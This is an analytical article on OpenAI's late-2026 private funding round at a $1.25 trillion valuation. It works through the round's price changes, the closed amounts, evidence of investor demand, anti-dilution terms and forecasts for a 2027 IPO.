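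On 12 September Altman told Fortune, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

Altman may have had the same reasons his advisers gave in June, but their objection about price soon looked weaker. On 15 September the Financial Times reported that large investors had approached OpenAI about a funding round valuing it at about $1.2 trillion, above the $1 trillion Altman had reportedly insisted on. Either price was no longer his main concern, or he doubted that the stock market would pay as much as these investors.

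An autumn listing would also have been awkward because OpenAI corrected its run-rate revenue in October from about $70 billion to $50 billion. During an IPO, that correction might have forced it to revise its S-1 and exposed it to lawsuits from share buyers. It is not clear that Altman had this risk in mind in September.

The new round was partly a way to postpone the IPO. One person told Bloomberg that any decision on the round would depend on when OpenAI listed, and another said the money could let the company wait one or two quarters longer. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion of cash in 2027. At that rate, $30 billion would last nine months and $11 billion a little over three.

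### How the price came down

The table uses the reported terms and treats every valuation as pre-money, although only the $1.25 trillion figure is certain to be. The prices per share assume that OpenAI still had the 1.24 billion shares implied by the March round.

| Date in 2026 | Reported terms | Valuation | Implied price per share | Change from March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Investors' approach | about $1.2 trillion | $969 | +41% |
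| 16 September | What OpenAI thought it was worth | at least $1.5 trillion | $1,211 | +76% |
| September | OpenAI's pitch for $30 billion | at least $1.4 trillion | $1,130 | +64% |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1,009 | +47% |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $1,009 | +47% |

*OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that two investors said OpenAI had first asked for a $1.5 trillion valuation, but that Friar said on television the figure came from a media report and never from the company. The New York Times had attributed the figure to people familiar with the matter, who stressed that OpenAI had decided nothing. OpenAI may have hoped for that valuation without formally requesting it.

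There is better evidence that OpenAI sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, the Financial Times cited documents it had seen when it reported that some investors had resisted that price. The final valuation of $1.25 trillion was 11% below OpenAI's pitch but 4% above the $1.2 trillion investors first offered.

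The correction to OpenAI's revenue may explain the cut. At a run rate of $70 billion, $1.4 trillion was 20 times revenue. At the corrected run rate of $50 billion, the same multiple would have given a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI settled for $1.25 trillion, or 25 times the corrected figure, so investors paid more per dollar of revenue than OpenAI had sought in September.

A falling stock market better explains the later cut in the size of the round. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. Alphabet's shares dropped 12% on 29 October, and by the next day's close the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its 6 October record. OpenAI had lowered its price a week earlier, so these losses cannot have caused that decision.

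### Comparing the new price with March

The $1.25 trillion excludes the new money, as CNBC reported in October and Friar later confirmed. The right figure to compare it with is the $852 billion from March, which includes the money raised in that round. Ehsan warned that the resulting 47% increase was only approximate because the basis of the March figure was unclear, but Axios had described that figure as post-money in March.

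The two valuations cover the same shares, those that existed after the March round and before the new one, so dividing one by the other gives the change in the share price:

$1.25 trillion ÷ $852 billion = 1.467, an increase of about 47%

Dina wrote in September that a $1.5 trillion round would roughly double OpenAI's valuation, but was instead counting from the March pre-money valuation of $730 billion, as some reports had in June. March investors, who bought in at $852 billion, would have gained 76%.

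The main uncertainty is the number of shares. OpenAI has probably issued more since March, to employees and perhaps to pay for acquisitions. If the total has grown by 3%, the new price would be about $980 a share, an increase of 42%.

The new money adds little to the valuation. OpenAI was worth $1.261 trillion with the first $11 billion included, and a full $20 billion would make it $1.27 trillion. Investors bought 0.9% of the company with that first $11 billion, while those in the March round had bought or agreed to buy 14.3%.

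### How much had closed

A private round can close in stages, with some investors paying at a first close and others joining later at the same price. OpenAI set 30 October as the deadline for commitments, and investors wired about $11 billion on 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The company could still raise up to $9 billion more.

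Six days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But on 1 December the Financial Times again reported that the first close had secured about $11 billion, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). Investors might have promised the extra $4 billion but not yet paid it, or it might have arrived after the first close. The $11 billion is the safer figure for cash received, since two separate reports support it and one describes the transfer.

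On either figure, the round was incomplete at the start of December, and OpenAI had given investors more time. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the lower targets to limited interest. OpenAI could leave the round unfilled without running short of cash, because it reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet. According to CNBC, it had described the round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO.

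### Evidence about demand at an IPO

The new round raised $11 billion at a price 47% higher than in March. The amount was far below March's total of $122 billion, but nearly matched the $12 billion that financial institutions and individuals supplied then. SoftBank also contributed to the new round, so purely financial investors probably supplied less than they had in March.

Some of the new buyers had other reasons to invest. The Financial Times expected investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, to be the largest backers, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. SoftBank had borrowed against its OpenAI shares, so a higher price made its collateral look safer. At the new price its stake of about 13% would be worth roughly $160 billion, up from $110 billion in March.

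The investment firms Coatue, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund also planned to buy. Their plans are better evidence of what a financial investor would pay, though Coatue and Andreessen Horowitz already owned shares from the March round and would benefit from a higher valuation. One adviser told the Financial Times there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

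The same adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. In March, individuals had bought three times as much stock as OpenAI had hoped to sell them. One adviser's clients are a small sample, and OpenAI's planned later offering to wealthy individuals at the new price would be a better test of demand.

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained that they could not see OpenAI's underlying finances clearly and that it was spending cash too quickly. The first complaint is understandable, because Friar said on television that the business had grown 70% in the third quarter, while quarterly revenue rose by 49%. Both figures could be true if she was comparing run rates at the end of each quarter, but an outsider could not tell. A public S-1 would largely settle such questions, but it would not necessarily raise the price,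 because it would also show everyone the losses that already worried private investors.

An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." OpenAI had wanted to finish its funding round before Anthropic listed because both drew on similar investors, but it had not raised all the money by then. Anthropic also sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion some investors had expected, which gave OpenAI's backers a reason to question OpenAI's valuation.

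But Anthropic's IPO also showed that private investors can underestimate public demand. In early November, several Anthropic shareholders thought a $1.5 trillion valuation was unrealistic, and one suggested about $1 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deutscher. Two weeks later Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose on the first day. Its underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, according to a 20 November report in EconoTimes.

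These extra shares, sold at $83 each, raised $12.2 billion, for a total of about $93.5 billion. That is more than SpaceX raised but less than the $100 billion Faisal gives.

Public investors therefore had enough money for a $60 billion OpenAI offering. The price they would pay is less certain, because OpenAI loses far more than Anthropic. At Anthropic's early December multiple of quarterly revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $980 billion, above the March valuation but 22% below $1.25 trillion. The round is reasonable evidence that an IPO could price above $688 a share, but weak evidence that OpenAI could sell $60 billion of stock at $1,009 a share, more than five times the amount it had sold privately at that price.

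The round also raised the valuation an IPO would have to exceed for every investor to gain. A listing at $1 trillion would have been enough in June, but it would now give the autumn investors a loss of about 20%.

### Protection against a lower IPO price

Investors who buy shortly before an IPO sometimes demand compensation if the company lists for less than they paid. OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the round, and no press report has described such a clause. If the round included one, its price would be weaker evidence of what the shares are worth.

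In 2014 the payments company Square sold preferred stock at $15.46 a share with an unusually generous guarantee. If Square went public, the buyers would get common stock worth at least $18.56 for each share. It listed the next year at $9 a share, so it had to give them about 10.3 million extra shares, worth roughly $93 million.

That went further than a full ratchet, which promises no profit. The milder and more common weighted-average clause lowers the price at which preferred stock converts into common stock, so that each investor gets more shares:

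new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the IPO, B is the number the IPO money would have bought at the old conversion price, and C is the number the company sells. If OpenAI raised $60 billion at the March share price of $687.69, A would be 1,250 million, B 59 million and C 87 million, so the conversion price would fall from $1,009 to about $988. The table shows what the investors who paid $11 billion would receive.

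| Protection | Shares received | Value at the IPO price | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 million | $7.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Weighted average | 11.1 million | $7.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Full ratchet | 16.0 million | $11.0 billion | none |

Even a full ratchet would take only about 0.4% of the company from the other shareholders, because the round was so small. OpenAI could therefore have offered one to get a higher headline price. There is no sign that it did, and the investors' reluctance suggests that any protection OpenAI offered was too weak to overcome their doubts.

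### The timetable for 2027

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less definite about the date than Friar had been when she spoke to staff in August. On 4 November he told a Wall Street Journal conference in California that he believed the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027, and he said yes when asked whether it could list then, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Being ready to list is a weaker commitment than listing, and Kitson notes that OpenAI wanted the new money partly in case the IPO slipped.

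On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI had already abandoned a 2026 listing, so the delay in the headline was not new. The report narrowed the existing target to a six-month window, which fits the extra one or two quarters that Bloomberg's source mentioned in September. OpenAI itself has not announced this timing.

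OpenAI still had not published an S-1 in late November, but a company aiming to list in the first half of 2027 would not need to yet. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and started trading 24 days later, about as quickly as SpaceX. At that pace, OpenAI could publish as late as the first week of June and still list by the end of the month.

US rules generally require a company listing for the first time after mid-February to include audited results for the previous year. Unless OpenAI lists very early in 2027, it will have to have its 2026 accounts audited first, so a listing between March and June is more likely than one in January or February. A public S-1 in the spring would be the clearest sign that OpenAI was keeping to the timetable.

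### Odds and forecasts of the first-day value

Prediction market traders were less confident than the company. In late November, FutureSearch cited odds of 28% that OpenAI would announce an IPO by June 2027. It took the figure from another website and did not give the contract's rules. If they resembled the rules of Kalshi's earlier contract, the June filing would not count as an announcement, which would come only just before trading began.

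The deadline is also ambiguous. "By June" could mean before 1 June, which would exclude one of the most likely months for a listing. But if traders had given OpenAI an even chance of listing in the first half of the year, with each month from March to June equally likely, they would have put the chance of a listing before 1 June at about 38%. The 28% is lower, which suggests that they expected OpenAI to miss the first half. That figure predates the report of 1 December, though, so traders may have raised it since.

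FutureSearch assumes a listing between mid-2027 and 2028. It forecasts OpenAI's market capitalisation at the end of its first trading day by combining three scenarios, which differ in when AI surpasses the best human scientists.

| When AI surpasses the best scientists | Probability | Median first-day value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027 | 12% | $3.83 trillion | $1.48–9.93 trillion |
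| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 19% | $2.35 trillion | $0.90–7.43 trillion |
| Not by mid-2028 | 69% | $1.30 trillion | $0.60–2.53 trillion |
| Combined | 100% | $1.55 trillion | $0.67–4.25 trillion |

These values are not directly comparable with the private valuation of $1.25 trillion, which includes employees' options and similar rights. FutureSearch counts only issued shares, which it expects to be 75% to 85% of that total. If OpenAI raised $60 billion at the autumn price of $1,009 a share, it would be worth about $1.32 trillion on the private measure. If issued shares were 80% of the total, its published market capitalisation would be $1.06 trillion at the same share price.

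On the same assumptions, the $1.3 trillion median for the most likely scenario implies a share price about 23% above the autumn round. The bottom of the combined range, $670 billion, implies about $640 a share, slightly below the March price. So FutureSearch thinks that investors who bought in March will probably have a gain at the IPO, and that those who bought in the autumn have a greater risk of a loss.

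For a listing in the first half of 2027, $1.3 trillion is probably a better guide than the combined median. The combined figure is higher because it includes a 31% chance of extraordinary scientific progress by mid-2028, most of which would come after the IPO. Investors might pay for that progress in advance, but only if they believed that OpenAI, rather than Anthropic or Google, would profit from it.

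FutureSearch also mentions possible safety pauses and California's lawsuit of 16 November, in which the state is asking for court orders against OpenAI. It treats both as limits on what investors would pay even if the technology advanced very quickly, and does not link either to the listing date.
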